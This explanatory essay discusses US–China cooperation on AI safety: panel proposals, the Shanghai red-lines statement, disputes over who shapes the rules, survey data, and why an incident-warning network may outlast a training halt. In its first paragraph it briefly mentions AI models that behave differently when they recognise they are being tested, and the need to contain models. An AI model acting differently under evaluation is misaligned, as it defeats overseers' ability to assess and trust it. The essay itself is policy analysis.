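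China Daily reported that at a Brookings Institution panel in October 2026, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, also on the panel, wanted technical work on containing AI models and on testing those that behave differently when they recognize a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, preferred standards and guidelines. He thought arms control was the wrong approach for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. His objection applies more to a limit on training than to a warning system, which needs little data to begin.

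Senior researchers from China and the West, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have asked for more through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for verifiable "red lines" that no AI system may cross, for developers to show that their models are safe before deployment, and for an international body where national AI safety authorities could share information on risks. That body would have to be open to many countries. The statement shows that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on wording, though none of them could commit a government. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, applies the idea of red lines to nuclear command. He thinks a total ban on AI there is unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

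The two countries disagree more sharply over who would own the result. According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that Washington alone had defined. She also said that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. AI Safety in China stresses that such views are not official policy, but Xi's government has long made the same complaint. If Washington presented a joint text as American, China would probably withdraw its support before any other country joined.

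### Objections and replies

Cai's worry about a closed club applies to a US–China text as much as to an American one. Countries that cannot train frontier models would live under rules written by the two that can, and both drafters would have a commercial interest in keeping newcomers out. Public opinion gives the objection some weight. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025, a median of 53 per cent across countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

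The European figure is inflated because nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, and people there were partly rating their own institutions. The survey is also a poor guide to how China's partners would react, since only four of the 25 (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) have joined WAICO. Pew did not ask about a joint text, and people who distrust both powers might still prefer rules that each has a reason to enforce against the other.

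A better reply to the objection is to limit what the founders control. They could write the first version of an incident text but give every member one vote on later changes and let any state join without the founders' approval. That would work for warnings but would be much harder for a halt, because neither power would let a majority of other states decide how much computing power its rival may use.

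If the drafters left out Europe and India, they would lose useful experience as well as goodwill. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so European officials have definitions and deadlines that Washington and Beijing would otherwise have to invent. India has a large technology industry and a long-standing objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it still refuses to join. Consulting both before the text is final would slow the talks by some months but need not give either a veto. The concessions made on that treaty in 1968 suggest that changes between the first draft and the vote can win over governments that did not help write it.

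Two rivals may also agree only to terms that require no sacrifice. The weak terms of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, did little to hinder a vast secret weapons programme. Weak agreements sometimes improve. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but its members agreed on a full phase-out three years later. The protocol provided for regular scientific reviews and allowed members to tighten the cuts by majority vote, without new ratifications. An AI agreement with neither provision would probably stay as weak as it began.

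Relations between Washington and Beijing could worsen at any time, over Taiwan or the trade truce that expires in January. China suspended nuclear talks over a dispute of this kind in 2024. An agreement to halt the training of larger models would then collapse, because neither side would hold back while the other continued. A network for sharing warnings about AI incidents has a better chance of surviving. If China stopped answering American calls, Australia could still warn Indonesia, and either could pass a message on. The network would depend less on the United States and China if more countries joined while relations were good.
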